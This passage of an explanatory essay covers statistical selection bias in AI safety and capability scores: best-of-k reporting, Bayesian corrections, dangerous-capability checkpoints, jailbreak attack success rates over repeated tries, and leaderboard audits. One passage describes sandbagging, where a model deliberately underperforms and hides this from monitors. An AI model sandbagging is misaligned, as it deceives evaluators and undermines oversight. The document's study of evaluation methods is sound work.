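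Andrews and Kasy prove this result for two kinds of prior, the probabilities that a Bayesian assigns before seeing the data. Selective publication leaves the conclusion unchanged if each study measures its own unrelated quantity and the reader knows how those quantities are distributed across all studies, but the reader must correct for selection if all the studies measure one common quantity. Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) had reached similar conclusions. In a simulation that drew a new true value for each observation, he computed uncorrected 95% intervals for the 932 cases that the selection rule had picked out, and 888 of them (95.3%) contained the true value.

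Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, explain the distinction with a university that sees only the exam grades of the students it admitted. To estimate the average ability of everyone who sat the exam, the university must allow for the missing grades. But it can ignore the admission rule when it estimates one admitted student's ability from that student's grade and what it knows about the whole population.

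A safety developer may well be somewhere in between. If a checkpoint fails and the team trains it a little more and tests it again, the new checkpoint is related to the old one but not the same model. Rasines and Young point out that it can be unclear which description fits, and they recommend making the correction anyway. But this can make a reader too doubtful. With the 200 models, a reader who started from even odds and made the correction would give a model with a published score of 93% a 47% chance of being one of the better ones, when the right figure is 88%. For a claim about safety, that error may do less harm than too much confidence.

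### The Bayesian case against any correction

Dawid's 1994 argument applies beyond his example of similar treatments. A Bayesian updates a prior with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't change if someone looks at the results before deciding which quantity to ask about. Dawid concludes, in a passage that Rasines and Young quote, that "no further adjustment for selection is required". Frequentist statisticians disagree because they judge a method by how often it would err over many repetitions, and a selection rule changes which repetitions lead to a report.

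Dawid noted that Bayesian calculations often give nearly the same numbers as uncorrected frequentist ones, which everyone agrees are wrong after selection. But he defended the logic of Bayesian updating and blamed the problem on careless priors.

A carelessly chosen prior can remove almost all of the correction for selection. In the refusal test, suppose a checkpoint scored 93%, the highest in its family, and a reader believes that the family's true rates average 90%. If the reader thinks these rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the checkpoint's expected true rate is 90.9%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 92.9%. A reader might choose the wider prior to express ignorance, but it implies that checkpoints typically differ by many points, which would make luck on a 400-request test trivial by comparison and leave no reason to worry about selection.

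Rasines and Young conclude that selection makes a neutral prior much harder to find, because a prior that is vague about the true value may still carry a strong assumption about whether selection matters. Dawid made a similar point in a comment on Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*. He wrote that the sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when someone picks what to estimate after seeing the data.

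One reply to Dawid, in Senn's earlier note, was to treat the class average as unknown, which makes the other results matter again. The 2013 essay explains how much a simple normal prior assumes when that average is treated as known. Specifying the prior's mean, spread and shape is like having already seen thousands of treatments, each measured in an enormous sample.

Senn then describes a case that needs a correction even with this prior. A laboratory takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. A Bayesian must allow for this choice because all ten averages estimate the same quantity, so the nine unreported ones are also direct evidence about it. The same is true of ten runs of one checkpoint on one prompt variant, so a developer who publishes only the best run cannot use Dawid's argument to ignore the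 selection, however good the prior.

Even where the uncorrected posterior is right on average, it can be badly wrong for particular models. Rasines and Young calculated 90% intervals from a standard normal prior and a measurement with an error variance of 0.2. They then simulated measurements at a range of fixed true values and kept only those above zero. Averaged over the selected cases that the prior predicts, the uncorrected intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. But when the true value is −0.5, the measurement exceeds zero only 13% of the time, and the intervals for those measurements contain the true value about 57% of the time. In a safety test, the corresponding cases are weak models that happened to score well, which are the ones a regulator most wants to catch.

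### What a reader of one score is missing

Dawid's argument applies to someone who has all the data, and most readers of a system card do not. Suppose an engineer runs the 400-request test twice on one checkpoint, with fresh requests each time, and gets 93% and 90.5%. Together, the two scores favour a true rate of 93% over one of 90% by 1.9 to 1. Because the engineer has seen both scores, that ratio stays the same whichever one the company later puts in its headline.

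A reader who sees only the 93% gets a ratio of 3.8 if they know it was the higher of two scores, and 7.4 if they believe it came from one planned test.

The engineer and the first reader both follow Dawid's principle of using all the data they have. The engineer has both scores, while the first reader has one score and knows the other was no higher, so the selection rule belongs in the first reader's likelihood. The second reader has left out something relevant. Dawid's claim and the correction for unpublished scores don't conflict, because they apply to people with different information.

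If the configurations really differ, the reader also lacks the overall distribution of scores. García Rasines, in *Notes. Week 5*, a set of lecture slides, presents a result called Tweedie's formula that shows exactly what this distribution contributes. For normal errors, the expected true rate of a configuration that scored x is

x + (standard error)² × (slope at x of the logarithm of the density of all scores)

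For the family of checkpoints whose scores average 90% with a standard deviation of 1.80 points, the slope at 93% is −3/1.80², or about −0.92 per point. Multiplying by 1.5² gives a correction of −2.1 points and an expected true rate of 90.9%, the same as shrinkage gave. The formula contains neither k nor the rule for choosing the winner. It also needs no separate guess about the prior, because a developer with enough scores can estimate their density directly. That estimate would be crude with only five or ten checkpoints, and an outside reader with one published score cannot make it at all.

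### When the best of several scores is better evidence than one

Selection that a reader cannot ignore may still do no harm if the reader allows for it, and it can even help. For configurations that all have the same true rate, a theorem by Di Tillio and colleagues gives the conditions under which the best of a known number of independent scores leads to better decisions than one score chosen at random.

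Whether selection can be ignored depends on the shape of the random error's distribution. If F(e) is the probability that one configuration's error is e or less, the probability that the largest of k independent errors is e or less is F(e)^k. Taking the maximum always moves errors upwards, but a reader who knows k can subtract the average shift, so what matters is whether it also makes the errors more or less spread out.

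For the Gumbel distribution, the shift is all that happens. Its formula, in suitable units, is

F(e) = exp(−exp(−e))

and raising it to the power k gives

F(e)^k = exp(−k · exp(−e)) = exp(−exp(−(e − ln k)))

This is the original curve moved to the right by ln k. If errors on the refusal test had this shape and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 scores would average 3.5 points higher than a single score and vary just as much. The selection would be harmless to an informed reader, who could subtract 3.5 points and have exactly as much evidence as one random score provides. It would still not be ignorable, because a reader who didn't make the correction would be 3.5 points too optimistic.

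The normal distribution produces fewer extreme high values than the Gumbel, so the highest scores bunch together. The best of 20 therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points, and a regulator who knows k makes fewer mistakes with it.

Exponential errors have the opposite effect. The standard deviation rises from 1.5 points for a single score to 1.9 for the best of 20. Exponential errors also have a sharp lower limit, which makes a single score unusually useful. If errors could only push a score upwards, any score below 93% would rule out a true rate of 93%, but the best of 20 scores would seldom be low enough to rule anything out. If two models had true rates of 90% and 93%, a regulator who saw one random score from each would pass the worse model 14% of the time and never fail the better one. With the best of 20, the cutoff with the lowest combined error would pass the worse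 model 27% of the time and fail the better one 9%.

The general test is to plot ln(−ln F(e)) against e, which gives a straight line for the Gumbel distribution. Each increase in k makes the published score better evidence if the curve bends downwards throughout, as it does for normal errors, and worse evidence if it bends upwards throughout.

When a developer publishes the best of a known number of scores, the reader at least learns that all the others were no higher. The reader doesn't learn this when the developer reports only a pass and the number of failures is unknown. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when errors are normally distributed, a decision-maker who sees only results above a cutoff is worse off than one who sees a random result, even when the decision-maker knows the cutoff. In the 92% example, a regulator who hears only about passes and adjusts correctly should require a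 score of about 93.1%. That regulator would pass a 90% model 22% of the time and fail a 93% model 36% of the time, compared with 16% for each error under one planned test.

The theorem is not a reason to withhold scores, because it compares the best of k with one random score, not with all k. With normal errors, the best score would in theory reveal the true rate exactly as k grew without limit, but its precision improves very slowly. The best of 100 still varies by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.15 for the average of all 100.

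Correlation between the scores also removes most of the benefit. At a score correlation of 0.7, the best of 20 has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, because picking the highest score does not reduce the error that all the checkpoints share. A regulator who knew both k and the correlation would make each kind of mistake about 13% of the time, only slightly less often than with one planned test.

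The benefit also depends on the reader having the right k, the number of configurations the developer tried. If errors are independent, a 90% model passes the best-of-20 cutoff of 94.4% only 3.6% of the time when the developer tried 20 configurations, but about 17% of the time when the developer tried 100.

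## Reporting the worst result instead of the best

A developer that publishes the highest of several refusal scores makes its model look safer. On a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, publishing the highest score makes the model look more dangerous. The inflation follows the same formula in both cases. But overstating a model's refusal rate may lead people to trust the model too much, while overstating its success rate on a dangerous task would probably lead to an unnecessary precaution.

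On average, the highest score is at least as high as the true success rate of the most capable checkpoint tested, because that checkpoint's score equals its true rate on average and the highest score can't be lower than that checkpoint's score. This holds even when the checkpoints' true success rates differ or their errors are correlated. Someone who wants to rule out a danger therefore has good reason to look at the highest score.

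### The checkpoints behind Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported the highest-scoring checkpoint on many of Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. It had found that some checkpoints did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. It therefore took what it calls a conservative approach and compiled the scores of every checkpoint into its final assessment. Together, the highest scores can describe a model that never existed, with the biology skill of one checkpoint and the hacking skill of another, but this is not a problem when they are used as an upper limit on danger.

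According to Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026), all evaluations use the final checkpoint with its safeguards unless otherwise noted. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic still tests several checkpoints and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend during training. Neither card's description of this process repeats the remark about the highest-scoring checkpoint, so readers have to check each test's description to learn which checkpoint produced the score.

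Safeguards also affect the result, because a test with them on measures what a user can get from the model rather than what the model can do. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's hacking tests, but with them it was about as capable. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so its score alone would have shown little about its skill. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version and found it well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 for the same purpose and found it more capable than Opus 5.

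### The highest of five scores on a dangerous task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% or 23% of the time. It tests five checkpoints with about 750 attempts each, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and publishes the highest score, 21.5%.

As the result of one planned test, 21.5% would favour neither rate, because it is midway between them. As the highest of five, it comes with the information that the other four scores were no higher. A checkpoint with a true rate of 20% scores 21.5% or lower 84.13% of the time, but one with a true rate of 23% does so only 15.87% of the time. If the errors are independent, the best-of-k formula gives a likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate of

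(0.8413/0.1587)⁴ ≈ 790

If the true rate were 23%, the highest of five scores would average 24.7%, and all five would be 21.5% or lower only about once in 10,000 times. If the true rate were 20%, all five would be that low 42% of the time. A reader who started with even odds between the two rates should therefore be more than 99.8% sure that the rate is 20%.

The calculation assumes that the five checkpoints have the same true rate. If their rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the published score is about 240 times as likely if the average rate is 20% as it is if the average is 23%, which is still very strong evidence for 20%.

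Whether a published score is the highest or the lowest matters as much as how many scores it was chosen from. If 21.5% had been the lowest of the five, it would have favoured the higher rate by 790 to 1. Similarly, a refusal score of 93% slightly favours a true rate of 90% over one of 93% if it is the highest of five independent scores, but favours 93% by more than a million to one if it is the lowest. A developer with a very safe model could therefore make a much stronger case by publishing its worst refusal score than its best, as long as readers knew it was the worst.

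Ratios this large require the errors to be independent. The table gives the ratio for the dangerous task at several correlations between scores, computed by numerical integration.

| Score correlation | Likelihood ratio for 20% over 23% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 790 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

If checkpoints on a dangerous-capability test are as closely correlated as Yang and Chen's model versions, the ratio is probably closer to 2 or 10 than to 790. For the refusal score that was the lowest of five, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the ratio from over a million to about 53. That is still much higher than the 7.4 from a single planned test.

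Correlation between scores also makes it more likely that the highest score will fall below the true rate. The score from one test of one checkpoint is below the true rate half the time. The highest of five scores is below it only 3% of the time if the scores are independent, but 24% of the time if their correlation is 0.7.

### When a low maximum is reassuring

A low maximum score is evidence of low ability only in the set-up the developer used. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Testing more checkpoints with the standard scaffold is a poor way to find such a gap. If every checkpoint succeeds 20% of the time with a weak scaffold and would succeed 40% of the time with a good one, the highest of 100 scores with the weak scaffold would average only 23.8%.

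Refusals can hide a skill in the same way. Suppose a checkpoint could complete 23% of the tasks but refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty. Its expected score is then about 17%. Testing a helpful-only version removes most of this problem, provided the change in training hasn't weakened the model's other abilities.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic used another model to look for sandbagging and refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, which covered the final checkpoint and two partly trained ones. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's argument that a model hiding its abilities might not always say so in its visible reasoning, but would be unlikely never to say so. Mowshowitz doubts that developers can rely on this for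 much longer, and thinks it might fail just when the danger becomes serious. Choosing the highest score gives no protection if every checkpoint held back, because that score would also be too low.

Testing at full effort is expensive, and developers and outside testers often do less. Anthropic says that it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier. It considers the trials unlikely to change the risk assessment for such models, which is reasonable if a stronger model has already been through them. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how far Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. It had access for ten business days, used five tasks for its capability tests and called the evaluation preliminary. A short evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous skill even with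 few tasks, but if it finds none, the testers may just have needed more time.

The choice of checkpoints matters as well. Suppose a model's true success rate rises by one point between each of ten checkpoints, from 16% to 25%. A developer that tests only the first five and publishes the highest score has followed its reporting rule, but the score will almost certainly be below 25%. Testing five nearly identical checkpoints is not much better, because it leaves the rest of training untested. One advantage of Anthropic's practice of considering the trend as well as the final candidate is that the trend can show whether scores were still rising at the last checkpoint tested, which would make a low maximum less reassuring.

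### False alarms and overstated models

Reporting the highest score can also lead to unnecessary safeguards. In the example of five checkpoints with independent errors, the developer might add safeguards whenever the published score is above 21.5%. If it published the score from one planned test, it would fail to add safeguards to a model with a true rate of 23% about 16% of the time, and it would add unnecessary safeguards to a model with a true rate of 20% equally often. If it published the highest of five scores, it would almost never miss the 23% model, but it would add unnecessary safeguards to the 20% model 58% of the time.

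A developer that takes the number of scores into account can set a higher limit, at about 23.2%, where the highest of five scores is equally likely under either rate. The developer would then miss the more dangerous model 5% of the time and raise a false alarm about the other model 8% of the time. Both mistakes are less common than with a single test, as the theorem on known selection predicts for normally distributed errors.

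When a developer must report its worst result, testing another checkpoint can raise the published score but never lower it. If the limit on that score stays fixed, a developer that wants to stay below it has a reason to test fewer checkpoints, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage. If the rule also specified which checkpoints to test, it would remove much of this incentive.

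A high maximum score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Anthropic could easily have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was able to automate an entry-level researcher's job if the model's test scores had been low enough, but they roughly reached the cutoff. Anthropic then relied on evidence that is harder to measure, namely its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold, although it admitted that confidently ruling out this ability was getting harder.

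The highest score can also overstate how well the released model performs. Suppose the true success rates of five checkpoints average 20%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their scores again have independent errors. The highest score then averages 22.1%. If the developer releases a typical checkpoint, the published score overstates its success rate by an average of 2.1 points. Even the checkpoint with the highest score has an average true rate of only 20.6%. The overstatement is harmless in a decision about safeguards, but a customer who wants the model for defensive security work would expect too much of it.

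METR says it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR's results may therefore overstate what the public version can do. But the risk that AI might speed up a developer's own research depends on the models its staff can use, including unreleased ones, so the stronger early version may be the right one to test for that risk.

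### Maxima over different numbers of attempts

Suppose two models both succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time. A developer publishes the higher of two scores for the older model and the highest of ten for the newer one. If the errors are independent and the standard error is 1.5 points, the published scores average 20.8% and 22.3%, so the newer model looks more dangerous even though both succeed equally often. Taking the highest of different numbers of scores can also hide a real increase. If the newer model's true rate is 22% and the developer tests it once, its score averages 22.0%, which is lower than the 22.8% expected for the older model if its score was the highest of 20.

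These differences are modest because each score is an average over hundreds of attempts. The effect is much larger when an evaluator takes the maximum separately for each task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt at a task, counting the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds gives a success rate of 67%. Publishing the highest of five whole-test scores would give an average of only 21.7%. Readers of a "best of five" figure therefore need to know whether the evaluator chose among whole-test scores or among attempts at each task. Anthropic sampled each Opus 4.6 checkpoint several times on tests in which a model works through a task over many steps, but doesn't specify in its general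 description of the process whether it averaged those samples or took the best.

Attack success rates raise the same problem. An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are meaningfully comparable and the test measures them accurately. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Such a trial would not show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

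One published comparison gave two methods unequal numbers of tries. It reported a success rate of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The first method generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the one to judge. The second method's rate came from a single response to each request. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The first method may still be better, but comparing these two rates is not enough to establish that.

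A reader also can't convert one kind of rate into the other with the formula above, because a model may be more likely to help with some requests than with others. Two models could each give harmful help 20% of the time on a single try. If the first always helps with one request in five and never with the others, its rate after 50 tries is still 20%. If the second has a 20% chance of helping with any request on each try, its rate after 50 tries is almost 100%. Someone who can keep trying would get harmful help with far more requests from the second model.

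Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in two small open models. As they made the models' answers more random, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also sent 160 plain requests to one of the models 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try. The two studies used different graders, and many of the requests were not clearly harmful, so neither figure is a good measure of how dangerous the model is. But most of the elaborate methods in the earlier study, which had about 50 tries each, scored below 60% on this model, so repetition alone may explain much of their apparent success.

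Grading errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. On a single try, this adds at most one percentage point to the success rate. Over 50 tries, a model that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on 39% of requests. Real graders tend to repeat the same mistake on similar answers, which would lower the figure, but a worst-case score still needs a more accurate grader than an average does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) follows Chouldechova and colleagues in treating the choice of attempts and the accuracy of the grader as separate questions.

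When developers report the worst result instead of the best, more attempts lower the safety score instead of raising it. Under OpenAI's worst-case rule, which requires safe behaviour in every attempt, a model with an independent 1% chance of giving unsafe help on each attempt would score 90% over ten attempts and 61% over fifty. Two developers could therefore publish these different scores for equally safe models.

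The simplest remedy is to give both methods the same number of attempts. In the comparison of 89% with 31%, the second method had already produced 500 versions of each request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting its successes over 392 of them. They point out that such a correction is usually possible afterwards only if the original team kept detailed records of each attempt. The existing records were not enough for their own analysis, so they had to run new experiments.

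## Testing a claim when the number of tries is hidden

The best-of-k formula requires k, the number of tries, which developers rarely publish. A reader can assign weights to the possible values of k, but these are guesses, and different weights can reverse the result. Some statistical methods avoid this guess, depending on what the developer releases. If the developer publishes only two scores, a reader can calculate how many hidden tries it would take to account for the lead. A reader who has every candidate's result on every request can estimate the inflation directly. The number of tries no longer matters if the selected candidate is scored on fresh requests.

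The language model studies below measured capability or general answer quality, on tests of programming, mathematics, law and similar subjects. They show how the methods behave, but they are a poor guide to how much safety scores are inflated.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Suppose a developer's model refuses 93.5% of the 400 harmful requests and a rival's model refuses 90%. The developer may have picked its model from several variants. Yang and Chen calculate the largest number of variants at which the lead would still be statistically significant, rather than guessing the actual number and correcting the lead for it. They liken this to the "file-drawer number" that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1979, which is the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a finding.

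Their model splits the error in each score into three parts. All the models share one part, because the list of requests may be hard for everyone. The developer's variants share another, and the last belongs to a single variant. Subtracting the rival's score from a variant's score removes the first part. Let w be the correlation between two variants' scores, and b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. If all the scores have the same standard error, the standard error of a lead is √(2(1 − b)) times as large, and two variants' leads over the rival have a correlation of

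r = 1 − (1 − w) / (2(1 − b))

Leads are correlated even when the scores are independent, because each lead is a score minus the same rival score. When w and b are both zero, r is 0.5.

The test then supposes that no variant truly beats the rival. Under that hypothesis, a large lead is most probable if every variant is exactly as good as the rival, so Yang and Chen use that case. If the published lead is z standard errors, the probability that the best of k variants leads by at least that much is

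p(k) = average over G of 1 − Φ((z − √r · G) / √(1 − r))^k

where G is the error that the leads share, drawn from a standard normal distribution. As in the earlier calculation for shared errors, the k-th power is the probability that all the leads stay below z once G is fixed, so one minus it is the probability that at least one reaches z.

When k = 1, p(k) is the ordinary p-value of a single planned comparison, and it rises with k. The reader increases k until p(k) passes 5%, the usual threshold for significance. The last value of k before that is the largest number of tries at which the lead is still significant. Repeating the calculation for different values of w gives a sensitivity curve.

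In the refusal example, if each model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, the lead's standard error is also 1.5 points. This gives a z of 2.33 and a single-test p-value of about 0.01. Numerical integration gives these limits.

| Lowest correlation assumed between any two variants | Most tries the lead can support |
|---|---|
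| None assumed (Bonferroni) | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | About 70 |

The first row uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies the single-test p-value by the number of tries. It is valid however correlated the variants are, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. But it is too strict when the variants are similar. A reader who suspects 20 tries would reject this lead under Bonferroni, and would accept it only if the variants' correlation was well above 0.7.

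The same table applies to the claim that the model refuses more than 90% of requests, which involves no rival. A fixed threshold has no error of its own, so r equals w. A rival correlation of 0.5 gives the same value.

The assumed correlation has to be the lowest correlation between any two variants. If a family has many near-copies and one very different variant, its average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a second real chance of a lucky score.

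A lead that passes shows that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival. If the lead's standard error is known, the same threshold also gives a released model that is no better than the rival less than a 5% chance of passing. A lead that fails doesn't show that the developer tried many variants, or that its model is no better than the rival.

### Which correlation belongs in the calculation

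An outsider cannot measure the correlation between variants that the developer never released. Public model families can suggest plausible values, if the correlation is calculated for the score that the developer published. For the fine-tuned Qwen family described earlier, that correlation was 0.46, whereas pooling all the questions gave 0.90. In the refusal example, a reader who used 0.90 would allow the developer about 70 tries, while one who used 0.46 would allow six.

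Yang and Chen trained six families of model variants and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. They fine-tuned most of them on example answers, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead. They trained one family with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the median and lowest correlations between pairs of variants.

| Family | Variants | Pooled questions, median | Headline score, median | Headline score, lowest |
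|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 20 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 20 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 10 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all weights | 5 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The training method affected how alike the variants were more than the base model did. DPO changed the Qwen model so little that the resulting variants were much more alike than those trained with other methods. Developers often use preference training such as DPO for safety too, so their late checkpoints may also be highly correlated, but tests on mathematics and general knowledge questions can't show whether they are.

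The pooled and headline correlations are the same for a single refusal test in which every request counts equally. The choice between them therefore matters only when a headline figure averages several tests.

### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by their average score on six capability benchmarks. They looked at 394 places where a model ranked just above one from another provider. Only three of these leads were statistically significant at the 5% level, even before any correction for selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

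This result arises mostly because nearly 400 models share one scale, so neighbouring scores are bound to be close. A developer advertising a safety lead would probably choose a rival with a more distant score. Still, the audit shows that ordinary noise can rule out a claim before anyone asks about hidden variants.

The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors, enough to support 11 tries under Bonferroni. With an assumed minimum correlation of 0.42, 0.56, 0.71 or 0.86, it could support 13, 17, 30 or 165. These figures treat the lead's standard error and the correlation with the rival as known, although both are estimates from the winner's own data, which selection may have distorted too. Allowing for that reduces the four limits to 7, 8, 11 and 30. (The Bonferroni figure makes no such allowance.)

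Yang and Chen used 27 tries as a reference value, the number of private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena. To pass the test at 27 tries, the top model's lead would need a minimum correlation of 0.69, or 0.85 after the allowance. Among twelve public families scored in the same way, the highest minimum was 0.79. The third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 standard errors would fail at just three tries. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every version of the test at 27 tries when Yang and Chen assumed a minimum correlation of 0.56.

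Twenty-seven tries is high but plausible. The leaderboard's public history lists 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. Of those organisations, 68% submitted at least two models and 3.2% submitted at least 27. These figures exclude any private tries.

The formula doesn't apply when the rival resembles the variants much more than the variants are assumed to resemble one another, as happened with the second-ranked model. It also assumes that the models' standard errors are similar. Yang and Chen checked it by redrawing the questions 100,000 times for families whose scores were all known. In one of 18 checks on families they had trained, the formula gave a probability of 18.5% and the simulation gave 18.9%, because fine-tuning had changed how much the variants' scores varied. They have an extended formula for such cases. Refusal scores would need it more often, because the standard errors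 of two models that refuse 90% and 97% of requests differ by more than the amount that caused this discrepancy. At a refusal rate of 99.7%, the test would produce about one harmful answer, too few for a normal curve to be a reasonable approximation.

The most serious limit is that the variants must exist before the test. The developer may choose among them in any way, but may not create new ones in response to the scores. A common way to fix a safety problem is to read the requests the model failed to refuse, retrain on similar ones and test again. The guarantee does not cover a team that does this, whatever value of k it reports.

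To use the curve on a refusal claim, a reader would also need the same grader's score for both models on each request. System cards usually give only percentages. The developer's previous model could serve as the comparison, which would at least keep the requests and the grader the same.

### Estimating the inflation from all the marks

Someone who can see every candidate's marks doesn't have to assume a correlation. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RULER for public leaderboards, where the marks of all the listed models are often available. A developer could also apply it to its own checkpoints. The method works as follows for N requests.

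1. Draw m requests at random with replacement, keeping all the checkpoints' marks on each request together. The default m is N^0.9, which is 219 for a 400-request test.
2. Score every checkpoint on the drawn requests and see which comes first.
3. Take that checkpoint's score on the draw and subtract its score on the full test.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N), here 0.74, because a small draw is noisier than the full test.

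The result estimates how far the top score exceeds the winner's true rate. Each repetition treats scores on the full test as the true rates and scores on the draw as the test results. Correlation between checkpoints needs no separate adjustment, because an easy request raises all their scores in a draw together. The same steps give a correction for every other rank, including the bottom one, where scores tend to be too low.

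Drawing m requests, fewer than the N in the full test, is important when several checkpoints are equally good. Their scores on the full test differ by luck, and if each draw had N requests, the checkpoint that got lucky would keep winning. In smaller draws, the noise is larger than these chance differences, so different checkpoints come out on top in different draws. The proof requires m/N to approach zero as the test grows. On a 400-request test, m is still more than half of N, so the theory is only a rough guide and the practical checks matter more.

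Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench instruction-following test with 50 tasks and 81 models. It exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, which RULER lowered to 78.3%. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

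To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the correction, and the other half to rescore the winner. Across the benchmarks, the winner's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. These errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because picking the winner on half as many tasks inflates its score by about √2 times as much.

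In 100 simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, where each model's true score was known, RULER reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, so a reader of one leaderboard still faces most of the original uncertainty.

RULER estimates an average over the winners that different draws would produce, and assumes that the requests are a random sample. It can correct too much when the real differences between candidates are about as large as the noise, which is nearly the case in the earlier example of checkpoints with a true spread of 1 point and a standard error of 1.5. It also takes the answers and the grader's verdicts as given, so it would miss the shifts of 20 points or more that Zhang produced by rewording the grader's instructions.

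When the number of tries is hidden, RULER's most important limit is that it can correct only for the candidates in the table. The 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified account for competition among the 173 public entries. If the winning team privately tested 30 versions and submitted the best, RULER doesn't correct for that earlier selection. An outsider could therefore apply RULER to a safety score only if the developer released the scores of every checkpoint it tested, including the rejected ones.

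### Testing the winner again on fresh requests

The simplest solution is *held-out confirmation*, in which the developer chooses a configuration by any method and then rescores it on requests that played no part in the choice. Suppose a checkpoint scored 93% as the best of an unknown number k of checkpoints, and then 91% on 400 fresh requests. The second score counts as a single planned test, so k does not enter the calculation. That score is about twice as likely if the true rate is 90% as it is if the true rate is 93%.

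*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of methods for results picked out of the data, notes two practical advantages of testing on fresh requests. The analyst needs only the standard formula for an error bar, and the selection can be informal, adaptive and unrecorded. This is the only method here that fully covers a developer who rewrites its prompts or retrains its model after seeing the scores. It works as long as the fresh requests had no influence on the final configuration.

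Splitting a test leaves less data for both choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score. If the developer splits an existing 400-request test, using 200 requests to choose and 200 to report, the score from each half has a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 1.5. The developer is then more likely to choose a worse checkpoint, and the reported score is less precise. The selection half still contains some usable evidence about the winner, which a method called data carving can recover. But data carving needs a special calculation that allows for how the winner was chosen, so it lacks the simplicity that makes splitting attractive.

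A team that kept only whole-test scores cannot split them by request. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative called data thinning, which adds noise to split each score in two. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the team would halve it, add a random number with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and choose a candidate using the resulting noisy half-scores. Subtracting the chosen candidate's noisy half-score from its original score leaves a remainder that is statistically independent of the choice. Doubling that remainder gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 2.1 points. In this simple form, the method requires normal errors, a known standard error and candidates whose errors are independent. The team must also choose without looking at the original scores.

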